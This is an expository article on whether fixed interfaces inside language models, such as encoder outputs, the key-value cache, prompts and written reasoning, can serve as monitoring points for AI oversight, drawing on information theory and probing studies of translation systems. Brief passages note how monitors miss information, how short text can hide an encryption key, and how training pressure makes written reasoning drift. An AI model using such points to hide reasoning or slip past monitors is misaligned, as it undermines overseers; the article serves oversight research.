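# Architectural bottlenecks as monitoring points for AI oversight

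## Encoders, decoders and the interfaces between them

An architectural bottleneck is a place inside an AI model that all information must cross to get from one part of the computation to another. Such places are of interest because it is hard to explain what modern language systems do. These systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers (parameters) that training adjusts automatically, and nobody can tell from those numbers alone why a network gave a particular answer. Some networks, however, consist of separate components that pass results from one to another at a fixed point, an interface, where an observer could place a check. The best-known example is the encoder-decoder model, in which one network processes the input and a second produces the output using the first network's results. Most large language models are instead decoder-only models,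 single networks without this division that treat prompt and answer as one sequence and predict it piece by piece.

### Tokens, vectors and layers

A model translating "The bank closed early" into French should produce "La banque a fermé tôt". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. This example treats each word as one token. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design on which nearly all current language models build. The paper's base model had a shared English and German vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, and its vectors had 512 numbers each. The model also adds a second vector to each token's vector to mark the token's position in the sentence, since otherwise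 word order would be lost.

At this stage "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about money as in one about a river. The transformer then passes its vectors through a stack of layers (six in the encoder of the 2017 model). In each layer, an attention step first moves information between positions, so the vector at "bank" can take in information from "closed", which suggests the financial meaning. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of overwriting it, and researchers call this running vector, one per token position, the residual stream.

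An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, suggest taking the word "query" literally, as a request for information. The layer compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the resulting scores into weights, and returns the weighted average of the values.

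A decoder writes one token, appends it to the sequence and runs again. The keys and values of the earlier tokens don't change between steps, so the software stores them for each layer in the key-value cache. Each new step takes the token just written as its input, and the only other information it receives from earlier steps is the cache.

### One vector for a whole sentence

The division into encoder and decoder is older than the transformer. It comes from machine translation, where in 2014 several groups were using recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and update a single internal state after each word. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) trained two such networks jointly in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*. The encoder's state after the last word summarized the source phrase, and the decoder received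 that summary at every step of writing. The group used the pair only to score candidate phrases inside a conventional translation system, raising the system's BLEU score (overlap with human translations, out of 100) from 33.30 to 33.87.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used neural networks to translate whole sentences. Their four-layer encoder produced 8,000 numbers, whether the sentence had four words or forty, and the decoder used them as its starting state. An ensemble of five such models reached a BLEU score of 34.81, against 33.30 for a phrase-based system.

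A second paper from the Montreal group, *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* by Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), reported that translation quality fell quickly as sentences grew longer. In one of its examples, a long English sentence about licensed marijuana and the distance between cannabis shops and schools came out in French as a remark on children's rights and a blood-collection business. According to the paper, a fixed-length vector lacks the capacity for a long sentence, so the network drops some topics to keep others.

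The vector's limited capacity was probably not the only reason for poor translations of long sentences. The Montreal networks had trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, so longer ones were also outside their training range. Sutskever and colleagues found that reversing the source sentence raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6 without enlarging the vector, and that their models then handled long sentences well. They guessed that reversal makes the network easier to train because it puts the first source words close to the first target words. Some of the apparent lack of capacity was difficulty in learning to use the capacity available.

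The remedy that lasted came from Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their encoder keeps a vector for every source word, 2,000 numbers each, half from reading the sentence forwards and half from reading it backwards. Before writing output word *i*, the decoder computes a fresh mixture of these vectors:

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

Here h_j is the vector for source word *j*, and the weights α_ij are positive and sum to one. A small network, trained along with the rest of the model, sets the weights by scoring how well each source word fits the decoder's current state. Language processing adopted this form of attention. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the attention model scored 26.75 BLEU, compared with 17.82 for the fixed-vector model, and showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. An attention model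 trained on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, still higher than the fixed-vector model trained on up to 50. The fixed-vector model correctly translated the first half of a sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, then turned "his status as a health care worker" into the state of his health.

### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

Bahdanau and colleagues called the fixed-length vector a bottleneck, meaning that it was too narrow. A later review, *Neural Machine Translation* (2020), uses the word in the same way. But a channel of any width can also be a bottleneck if information has no other route.

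Attention widened the interface between encoder and decoder. A forty-word sentence now crossed it as 80,000 numbers, compared with 1,000 in the fixed-vector baseline. However, all the information the decoder receives about an input such as "The bank closed early" still comes through the encoder's vectors.

For oversight, it matters most that information has no way around the bottleneck, because an observer there misses none of it. The bottleneck's width affects how hard that information is to read. The encoder's output carries all the information about the source, but not everything that shapes the translation, because the decoder also draws on the words it has already written and on what it learned in training.

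### Cross-attention

The transformer removed the recurrent networks and kept the two-part layout. Each decoder layer gained an extra step, cross-attention, in which the decoder takes a weighted mixture of the encoder's output vectors. The formula is the one that Vaswani and colleagues use for attention in general:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

This is called *cross*-attention because the queries Q come from the decoder, while the keys K and values V come from the encoder's final output. Q has one row for each output position, and K and V have one row for each source token. With *m* output positions and *n* source tokens, QKᵀ is an *m* × *n* table of scores. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the length of a query or key (64 in the base model), stops the scores from growing with *d*, which would push nearly all the weight onto one token and make training difficult. The softmax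 function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one.

Suppose the decoder has written "La" and is about to choose the next word, and its query gives scaled scores of 0, 3, 1 and 0 for "The", "bank", "closed" and "early". The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.04, 0.81, 0.11 and 0.04, so the decoder receives a mixture of the four words' value vectors, with about four-fifths of the weight on "bank". The base model does this eight times in parallel in each of its six decoder layers, producing 48 such rows of weights for every token it writes.

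These weights are easy to display. Bahdanau and colleagues printed them as grids, which show the model matching "Area" in "European Economic Area" with the French "zone", skipping over two words. Researchers dispute whether such weights explain an output.

The encoder finishes computing the vectors it passes to the decoder before the decoder writes anything, and the decoder cannot alter them. A check on those vectors could therefore run before there is any output.

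### The decoder-only layout

*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the two architectures by how they handle dependencies. An encoder-decoder model has three separate attention modules, which relate input to input, output to output, and output to input (cross-attention). A decoder-only model handles all three with a single module. In a translation task, for example, the instruction, the English sentence and the French translation form one sequence, and queries, keys and values all come from the same stack.

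A mask prevents each position from drawing on later ones. In the running example, "bank" can no longer draw on "closed", which comes after it, so the model has to work out the meaning of "bank" at some later position. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect in Gemma 3, a decoder-only family from Google, where image tokens cannot attend to a question that follows the image. In T5Gemma 2, an encoder-decoder that Google built from Gemma 3, the image and question enter the encoder together and can attend to each other.

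In a decoder-only model, information passes from the prompt to the answer through the key-value cache, which has entries at every layer. The largest models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison have about 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only version has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it stores 262,144 numbers of keys and values for each prompt token. In its encoder-decoder counterpart, the encoder passes 4,096 numbers per token to the decoder. The cache need not hold 64 times as much information, since the layers build on one another and much of it may be redundant. But it is spread across all the layers, and the same parameters process the prompt and generate the answer.

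*T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) describes an intermediate design, in which the decoder attends to its own earlier tokens and to the encoder's output in one operation, under a single softmax. Information from the source still reaches the decoder only through the encoder's output, but the attention weights on source tokens no longer sum to one, because the softmax also gives weight to the decoder's own tokens. In tests on an earlier 2-billion-parameter base, merging the two kinds of attention saved 6.5% of the parameters and lowered the average benchmark score by about 0.3 points. Allowing cross-attention in only one decoder layer out of six lowered the score by 1.3 points, and the team rejected that option.

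### Where encoders survive

General-purpose language models are now almost all decoder-only. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) lists the dense models of IBM's Granite 4.2 and Google's Gemma 4 as decoder-only, and the encoder-decoder it covers is adapted from Gemma 3. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues attribute the shift mostly to the success of the GPT models, and do not take it as proof that encoder-decoders are incapable. They trained both kinds from scratch, at sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters, which is far below the size of leading models. In pretraining, the decoder-only models nearly always did better for the same amount of computation. One likely reason is that a decoder-only model learns from predicting every token in a text, whereas the encoder-decoder used the first half of each text as input and learned only from predicting the second half. After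 further training on instructions, the two kinds performed about equally well, and the encoder-decoders ran more efficiently.

Google still releases small encoder-decoder models. Google's *T5Gemma* announcement noted that encoder-decoders often excel at translation and summarization but had received little attention. The successor, T5Gemma 2, comes in three sizes, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and Google's *T5Gemma 2* announcement recommends it for experiments and for use on devices. The encoder-decoder design began in translation, but its advantage there has become slight. On the WMT24++ benchmark, the largest T5Gemma 2 scored 49.2 after pretraining, against 48.4 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which is little more than half its size. After further training, which was much lighter for T5Gemma 2, the scores were 46.5 for T5Gemma 2 and 47.0 for Gemma 3.

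Speech recognition offers better examples. Transcribe, a 2-billion-parameter model that Cohere released in 2026, is an encoder-decoder with cross-attention. According to Cohere's documentation, most of its parameters are in the encoder, which passes its output to a lightweight decoder. It led speech recognition benchmarks at its release (The Decoder, *Cohere releases open source model that tops speech recognition benchmarks*). Other developers keep the encoder and drop the cross-attention. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, from December 2026, runs audio through an encoder and an adapter, which produce 12.5 vectors per second of sound, and places those vectors directly into the token sequence of an ordinary language model. The audio still has to pass through those vectors to reach the text, but after that the system behaves like any decoder-only model.

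### Monitoring and auditing

An interface could be used for monitoring or auditing. Monitoring means checking a model's behaviour or internal state while it runs, for instance to stop an answer before it reaches a user, so it has to keep up with every request. Auditing is an in-depth examination of a model, often by outsiders, to find out what it does and why, and it can take weeks for a single model.

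A common tool for both is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers freeze the model, run text through it and train the classifier on the resulting vectors. A probe for the running example might take the vector at "bank" and predict whether the sentence is about money or a river. If it succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the vector contains that information, though the model may not use it.

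Other checks work on text, such as the chain of thought a reasoning model writes before it answers. A person or another model can read this text without access to vectors. The model's opaque serial depth, which is how much it can compute between readable steps, limits what such a reader can catch.

A bottleneck guarantees that information passes through a known point, but not that anyone can interpret it there or that their interpretation captures what drove the output. Encoder-decoder models have such a point by construction. In a decoder-only model, an observer has to choose among many layers, unless the designers add a layer meant for human readers or the model puts its reasoning into words. Do these explicit interfaces make a model easier to monitor and audit than an undivided network, and how much do they reduce its ability?

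## What an interface needs to be a useful monitoring point

Some researchers think the division between encoder and decoder makes a model easier to understand. In June 2025, Palikhe and colleagues wrote that encoder-decoder models offer "better input representation control" than decoder-only ones, and that researchers can explain them at both the encoding and the decoding stage. They gave no source for the comparison. In September, they published a longer survey under nearly the same title, where they left out that sentence and listed cross-attention among the things that make encoder-decoders hard to interpret. They still said that cross-attention lets researchers trace information from one component to the other.

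In *LegoNN*, Dalmia, Okhonko and colleagues (2022) build encoder-decoder models from interchangeable parts. They argue that interpretable interfaces let engineers monitor how well each part works and what it contributes to the result. They think ordinary encoder-decoders lack such interfaces, because a single number in an encoder's output has no physical meaning and its properties can change with the random seed (which sets the parameters' starting values) even if the data, task and design stay the same.

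A fixed handover point needs four more properties to be useful for monitoring. Suppose an observer watches one for signs that a model is about to leave something important out of a summary. The interface needs *completeness*, because information may otherwise reach the output by another route. It needs limited *capacity*, with enough for the task and little to spare, because otherwise so much may cross that nobody can account for it all. It needs *readability*, because the information may be present in a form the observer cannot use. Its readings also need *stability*, because the next round of training may change what the numbers mean.

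### Completeness

Information theory gives completeness an exact form. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero when the two are unrelated, and one bit when X is a fair coin toss and Y is a correct record of it. Now suppose that X affects Y only through Z, so that influence runs X → Z → Y. The data processing inequality then holds:

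I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

The proof is short. One can add up what Y and Z together reveal about X in either order:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The bar means "given". Once Z is known, Y adds no information about X, so I(X;Y|Z) is zero. Since I(X;Z|Y) cannot be negative, I(X;Y) is at most I(X;Z).

Suppose a translator receives one of eight equally likely sentences. Identifying the sentence takes three bits. If the encoder groups the sentences into four pairs and produces one distinct output per pair, it passes on only two bits, so no decoder can produce a translation that carries more than two bits about the source.

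In an encoder-decoder model, X is the source text, Z is the encoder's output and Y is the whole translation. The decoder also reads the words it has already written, but the chain still holds because the source could influence those words only through Z. An observer who has Z therefore has all the information about the source that could affect the translation. A design that also let the decoder copy words directly from the source would lose this guarantee.

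The guarantee does not cover what the decoder learned in training or the words it has already written. If someone trained the decoder to replace every mention of a bank with the name of one particular company, the encoder's output would contain no trace of the name. Many systems also pick each word partly at random. A decoder that happened to begin with "La rive" (the riverbank) instead of "La banque" would probably continue with a sentence about a river, even though the encoder's vectors would be the same for either opening.

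### The prompt is a bottleneck too

In either architecture, every path from a request to an answer starts at the prompt, so the prompt is a complete bottleneck for the request. People can also read it without any tools. The encoder computes its output from the prompt alone, so by the data processing inequality, its output cannot contain more information about any property of the prompt than the prompt itself does.

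Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the vectors of BERT, an encoder-only model from Google, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. This holds if different sentences always produce different vectors, which they consider a mild assumption. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) presents a similar result for decoder-only models, whose internal vectors almost surely determine the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains that this paper's main result concerns a single vector, the final one at the last token. By this standard, a decoder-only model also has a complete interface.

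Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate how much a monitor can gain from having more to read. They compare an ideal monitor that sees the prompt X and the model's written reasoning Z with an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. Both predict an attribute Y of the output, for instance whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. The gain in accuracy, δ, has a limit:

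0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

The bound also applies if Z is an encoder's output. The prompt completely determines that output, so I(Y;Z|X) is zero and the ideal monitor gains nothing from seeing it. An ideal monitor has an exact specification of the model and unlimited computing power, so it can compute what the model will do from the prompt. The same would be true of written reasoning if a model always wrote the same reasoning for the same prompt.

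Real monitors have neither advantage, so an interface could be useful to them. It adds information to the prompt only if a monitor can read from it what the model has inferred. For example, the sentence "The bank closed early" does not come with a label for the meaning of "bank". If a simple probe can read the meaning from the encoder's vector, the observer does not have to work it out separately. A more useful case for oversight would be a harmless-looking request whose harmful purpose the network has detected.

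### Capacity

If an encoder has 512 input positions and outputs 1,024 numbers per position at 16 bits each, its output holds 512 × 1,024 × 16 = 8,388,608 bits. A 24-layer decoder-only model of the same width stores a key and a value of that size at every layer, so its key-value cache holds 2 × 24 = 48 times as many bits for the same 512 positions. One token from a vocabulary of 262,144 holds 18 bits, because 2^18 = 262,144.

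| Where the observer looks | Maximum number of bits |
|---|---|
| Key-value cache, 24 layers | 402,653,184 |
| The same cache, with four attention heads sharing each key and value | 100,663,296 |
| Encoder output | 8,388,608 |
| Text of 512 tokens | 9,216 |
| One token | 18 |

The second row reflects grouped attention, a common way to save memory in which several attention heads share one set of keys and values. The cache is 12 times the size of the encoder's output with four heads to a group, but only three times the size with sixteen. The gap between the two architectures therefore depends on a design choice unrelated to oversight.

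These figures are limits on storage, and the actual content is much smaller. A prompt of 512 tokens can carry at most 9,216 bits. The model computes both the encoder output and the prompt's cache from that prompt, so neither can contain more information than the prompt does. The encoder's output has about 910 times the room needed to store 9,216 bits. The network can use the spare room to repeat a fact, spread it over hundreds of numbers or arrange it in some other way, and an observer does not know in advance which. The observer has even more places to search in the larger cache.

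Finite capacity also qualifies the results about unique vectors, because they assume infinitely precise numbers. A vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers holds 16,384 bits, the equivalent of 910 tokens. There are more possible 911-token prompts than such vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. Collisions between real prompts may still be rare, because ordinary text makes up a tiny fraction of possible token sequences.

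Written text is by far the narrowest interface in the table, at 18 bits per step, and an observer can read all of it. It can still hide content, since eight tokens hold 144 bits, enough for a 128-bit encryption key. Designers also cannot narrow an interface as much as they like. Early translation systems encoded each sentence as a fixed-length vector, and long sentences lost half their meaning.

### Readability and usable information

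*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of encrypted enemy messages. By the standard definition, the messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone else. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh et al., 2021) describes replacing each sentence with a unique whole number. This loses no information, but the numbers are much less useful than BERT's vectors for predicting anything about the sentences.

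Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to an observer. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer can use, such as all linear classifiers. Each rule *f* takes what the observer sees, *x*, and assigns a probability to every possible value of the property *y*. The remaining uncertainty is what the best available rule leaves:

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

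Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with seeing nothing (∅):

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, the two can differ greatly. Suppose "bank" refers to money in half of a set of sentences and to a river in the other half, so an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about its meaning. Apart from position information, the vector that enters the encoder at "bank" is the same in every sentence, so it provides zero usable bits. If a linear classifier applied to the vector that leaves the encoder always gives the right meaning a probability of 90%, the remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so the observer has gained about 0.85 usable bits.

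Computation can thus increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that computation adds no new information but makes existing information easier to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a property that a network encodes in a highly nonlinear form, so that much information about it is present but little is usable. Recovering a prompt from a decoder-only model's vectors is a problem of this kind, which *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

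The size of V matters in practice for oversight because a monitor may be limited to a small probe, while an auditor can train much larger ones. The auditor might therefore be able to read an interface that the monitor can't.

A bigger probe may compute a property that the model itself has not inferred. Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of mutual information. They saw no difference between finding a property in the vectors and learning to compute it from them. Hewitt and colleagues replied that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate. An observer who only wants to know whether a request is harmful can follow Pimentel and colleagues, since it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe works it out. But an observer who wants to know what the model has inferred learns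 little from a probe that could have made the inference alone.

Pimentel and colleagues also compared BERT's vectors with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information about a word's part of speech, but probes did slightly worse with them in six of eleven languages. In Basque, probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT, compared with 0.29 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and urged researchers to study how easily information can be extracted rather than how much is present.

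A method from Hewitt and colleagues comes close to what an overseer needs. It measures how much usable information a model's vectors add to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the vectors together, then subtract the first score from the second. Using a context-free vector for each word as the baseline, they found that part-of-speech information lasts into deeper layers of two language models than earlier probing had suggested. The natural baseline for an overseer testing an interface would be the prompt.

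A readable interface still needs a competent monitor. Anwar and colleagues divide a real monitor's shortfall into two parts. The first is an information gap, where the monitor cannot tell from the reasoning what the model will do. The second is elicitation error, where the monitor would misjudge the output even if it knew the output. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem when current models reason in writing. For raw vectors, the information gap is probably larger, and that is the part a better interface could reduce.

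### Stability under training

In *Enforcing Encoder-Decoder Modularity in Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), Dalmia, Mohamed and colleagues tested how much the meaning of an encoder's output depends on chance. They trained two speech recognizers that differed only in their random seed, and each got 8.5% of words wrong on recorded telephone conversations. When they connected each encoder to the other's decoder, the error rates rose to 569% and 597%. (The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts wrongly inserted words.) Since even a decoder that worked well with its own encoder could not use the other encoder's vectors, a probe would probably fail in the same way. A monitoring team would therefore have to rebuild its probes whenever developers retrained the encoder from scratch.

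In another pair of systems, the group also trained the encoder to predict the transcript directly from its vectors, which did not make the encoders interchangeable. The intact systems improved to error rates of 7.8% and 7.9%, but swapping encoders raised the rates to 851% and 747%. The decoder still used the raw vectors, so the readable predictions were not a bottleneck.

Sending everything through the labels worked. In this design, the encoder gives a probability to each entry in a fixed vocabulary of word fragments, and the decoder receives only those probabilities. Two such systems had error rates of 8.7% and 8.8%, which became 9.0% and 8.6% after the swap. Engineers could also measure each part separately. The first system's encoder got 11.9% of words wrong on its own, and the decoder reduced this to 8.7%. The design lost little accuracy. In the later LegoNN experiments, the best model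 of this type matched an ordinary encoder-decoder in speech recognition and fell 0.8 BLEU short in translation.

The design's success depended on limited capacity. When the group passed on the logarithms of the probabilities, which preserve differences among very unlikely fragments, the error rate of the intact systems fell to 8.0%, but after a swap it jumped to 61% and 55%. According to the group, the decoder had come to rely on patterns of error among the unlikely fragments. This is an example of leakage, in which an interface carries information that its labels do not show. A version that passed on only a ranked list of the 20 most likely fragments, without probabilities, still worked after swapping. With a vocabulary of 100 fragments, one of the sizes the group used, such a list holds about 130 bits per time step, compared with 16,384 bits for a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers.

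Even ordinary language can lose its meaning as an interface if training rewards only the final result. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected two separately trained translation models so that the first turned French into English and the second turned that English into German. They then trained the pair together, rewarding the first model only for the quality of the German. The German improved from 16.30 to 24.51 BLEU, while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports a similar result in a similar setup, where the German gained 11.32 points and the English lost 10.2. Training can put comparable pressure on a reasoning model's chain of thought.

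Rewarding fluent English is only a partial remedy, because a sentence can be fluent and still have the wrong meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "democracy is a political system" to convey two elephants and a lion. They therefore added a second reward for English that matched a photograph of the scene. With both rewards, the English recovered to between 23.65 and 26.24 BLEU, depending on the text used to judge fluency, and the German rose to about 28, higher than when the English was free to drift. A model that translated French into German without English in between scored 30.73, so using a readable interface lowered the German score by nearly three points in this experiment.

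## What probing found in the encoders of translation systems

The vectors that an ordinary encoder passes to its decoder only have to be usable by that decoder, and their meaning can change with the random seed. A probe may still recover some information from them. Between 2016 and 2020, several research groups tested this on machine translation systems. The systems were small by present standards, and the researchers mostly looked for grammar, for which labelled text and automatic taggers already existed.

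### Reading grammar from a frozen encoder

In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) used the vectors of a translation encoder to predict properties of English sentences, such as tense and part of speech, and to generate syntax trees. They found that autoencoders, which have the same design but learn only to reproduce the input sentence, memorized sentences without learning their syntax.

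In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues probed recurrent encoder-decoders with attention, which they had trained on transcripts of TED talks in language pairs such as Arabic and English. Their probe was a small network with one hidden layer that predicted each word's grammatical tag from the frozen encoder's vector. Freezing the encoder prevented the probe's training from adding information about the tags to the vectors.

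On hand-tagged Arabic text, the probe identified the correct part of speech for 80.3% of words when the translation system treated each word as a unit, and for 93.7% when the system built words from their letters. Software designed for the task reached about 95%. Building words from letters helped most with words missing from the training data. In an Arabic-to-Hebrew system, it raised accuracy by 37.6 points on those words and by 14.3 points overall. A probe can therefore score well on average but poorly on rare inputs, which may be the most important ones to catch in monitoring.

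In two-layer encoders, probes read grammar better from the first layer's vectors than from the second layer's, which are the encoder's final output. The second layer still improved the translations, by 1.11 BLEU in the word-based Arabic-to-Hebrew system. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that lower layers deal more with the structure of words and higher layers more with their meaning.

The decoder's vectors also contained grammatical information. On automatically tagged Arabic text, probes scored 89.6% with vectors from an Arabic-to-English encoder and 86.7% with vectors from an English-to-Arabic decoder, according to a revised version of the paper. When the group removed attention from both systems, the encoder's score fell to 74.1% but the decoder's fell only to 85.5%. This is probably because a decoder without attention no longer uses the encoder's vectors for individual words, so training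 does less to make each vector describe its own word. If so, the design of the interface between encoder and decoder affected what an observer could read there.

The group's larger study, *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019), added probes for syntax and meaning. For example, in the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA", a probe for semantic relations has to identify Obama as the one who receives and Netanyahu as the one affected. Parts of speech and word structure were again easiest to read in the lower layers, while word meanings and relations between distant words were clearer in the higher ones. Multilingual systems had richer vectors than bilingual ones.

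### Different target languages, similar syntax

A probe's score needs a baseline because some labels are easy to guess from the current word alone. For example, "dog" is nearly always a noun. *Encodings of Source Syntax* (Chang and Rafferty, 2020) therefore compares its probes with a rule that predicts the most frequent label for the current word, which is the best any fixed rule can do using only that word.

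The researchers trained encoders on about 11 million English sentences from United Nations documents, each with a decoder for Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian, Spanish or English. They then trained probes to identify the phrases that contain a word. In the syntax tree for "The bank closed early", "bank" is a noun, its parent is the noun phrase "The bank", and its grandparent is the whole sentence. For each encoder and each level of the tree, they trained 20 probes from different random starting points.

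The five encoders that translated into another language beat the baseline on the wider structure of a sentence (parents, grandparents and great-grandparents). They fell slightly below it on parts of speech, so their vectors were no better than the word alone for telling a noun from a verb. The target language made little difference, with scores for the five varying by less than two percentage points at each of the three higher levels, even though translation quality ranged from 24.9 BLEU for Chinese to 56.3 for Spanish.

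The English-to-English system was an autoencoder. It reproduced its input almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 99.9, yet probes on its vectors did not consistently beat the baseline. The vectors must have contained nearly all the information in the sentence, including its syntax, but not in a form that a small probe could use. Learning to translate apparently made that information easier to extract than learning to copy did.

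Chang and Rafferty also trained recurrent networks with the same architecture as the encoders to predict the same labels directly from text. These networks did worse than the probes at all three higher levels, probably because they learned from only about 160,000 labelled words. An observer with few labelled examples can therefore do better by probing an encoder that has already learned from millions of sentences.

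Chang and Rafferty compared the 50 sentences on which the probes were most accurate for great-grandparents with the 50 on which they were least accurate. The easy sentences averaged 9.3 words and the hard ones 21.7. Sixteen of the hard sentences, and none of the easy ones, left out words that mark structure, as "Grant, the star baker" leaves out "who is". The encoders seem to have relied on explicit cues such as "to" and "not". They also processed text strictly from left to right, so they could not use a later "said Alex" to recognize a quotation.

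### Where translation happens

*Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers* (Xu, van Genabith and colleagues, 2020) used an English-to-German transformer with six encoder layers and six decoder layers to test whether the encoder only analyses the source sentence and leaves translation to the decoder, as one might expect. If the work were divided this way, an observer at the interface would see how the model interpreted the input but not what it was going to output.

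The probe passed the vectors from one layer through a trained linear map and into the model's own frozen output classifier, which normally picks the next German word. The score was how often the classifier picked the word in the reference translation. For encoder layers, English positions also had to be matched with German ones, using the combined weights of the model's 48 cross-attention heads.

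| Vectors from | Encoder, words correct | Decoder, words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 40.7% | 13.7% |
| Layer 2 | 43.8% | 26.1% |
| Layer 3 | 45.5% | 34.1% |
| Layer 4 | 47.1% | 55.0% |
| Layer 6 | 49.2% | 70.8% |

Translation thus begins in the encoder, and the first three decoder layers do surprisingly little of it. However, when the group replaced the encoder with one with random parameters, the same method still got 23.7% of the words right, so nearly half of the encoder's 49.2% does not depend on anything it learned.

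The group also produced translations from the encoder without any of the decoder's layers. These scored 48.6 on single words, compared with 62.0 for the full model. They scored 13.5 on ordinary BLEU, which also rewards correct sequences of words, compared with 33.3 for the full model, because the German words stayed in English order. A monitor at the interface could therefore predict some of the words in the output but not their order.

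Since some decoder layers contributed little, Xu and colleagues moved layers from the decoder to the encoder. A model with ten encoder layers and two decoder layers translated 2.3 times as fast as the original and scored slightly higher, at 28.47 BLEU compared with 27.96. The probe's accuracy at the encoder's output hardly changed (50.4%), but the two remaining decoder layers reached 68.8%, nearly as much as six had before. By this measure, the interface between the encoder and decoder carried about the same amount of finished translation, even though the two now had very different sizes.

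### Narrowing the interface on purpose

Attention gave the decoder a separate vector for each source word, which left researchers without a single vector for the whole sentence. Cífka and Bojar (2018), in *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?*, restored a fixed-size summary. Their encoder computes several weighted averages of its word vectors:

M = A H

H has one row for each source word. Each row of A holds the weights for one average, or "head", and sums to one. M therefore has one row per head, however long the sentence is. The decoder attends to the rows of M and never receives the word vectors. With two heads, it might receive "The bank closed early" as one vector mostly about "The bank" and another mostly about "closed early".

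The group trained English-to-Czech models on 57 million sentence pairs and tested the summaries on ten classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Ordinary attention scored 22.2 BLEU. A summary with eight heads scored 18.4 and averaged 70.0% accuracy on the classification tasks. With a single head, BLEU fell to 14.8 while classification accuracy rose to 73.4%. One model scored only 5.4 BLEU but still reached 73.0%. Across the Czech models, the correlation between BLEU and the various measures of meaning averaged −0.57. The pattern was weaker in English-to-German models.

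Cífka and Bojar guess that a model that can follow the source sentence superficially will do so and spend its capacity on getting the exact words right. They also found that the heads divided each sentence into stretches of roughly equal length, regardless of grammar. So if a paraphrase swaps the subject and object, as a change from active to passive does, their information ends up in different parts of the summary. None of the translation models' summaries scored as high as a plain average of standard word vectors, which reached 75.8% on the same tasks.

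A group in Helsinki used the same kind of summary to connect many languages. In *Multilingual NMT with a language-independent attention bridge* (Vázquez, Raganato and colleagues, 2018), each language has its own encoder and decoder, and all of them share one summarizing layer, the attention bridge. The motive, according to *Democratizing Neural Machine Translation with OPUS-MT* (2022), is that a translation reflects a sentence's meaning in another language's words and so can resolve ambiguities. French, for instance, has different words for a river bank and a financial bank. A layer that serves several languages might therefore come to represent meaning independently of language, which would make it an attractive place to monitor.

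Sharing the layer did not by itself produce a common code. When the group trained the system only on translations into and out of English, it failed completely at German-to-French, scoring 0.83 BLEU. They believe the German encoder had learned to produce vectors only for the English decoder. After they added the task of copying sentences within each language, the German-to-French score rose to 26.46, still well below the 38.22 of a system they had trained on that pair.

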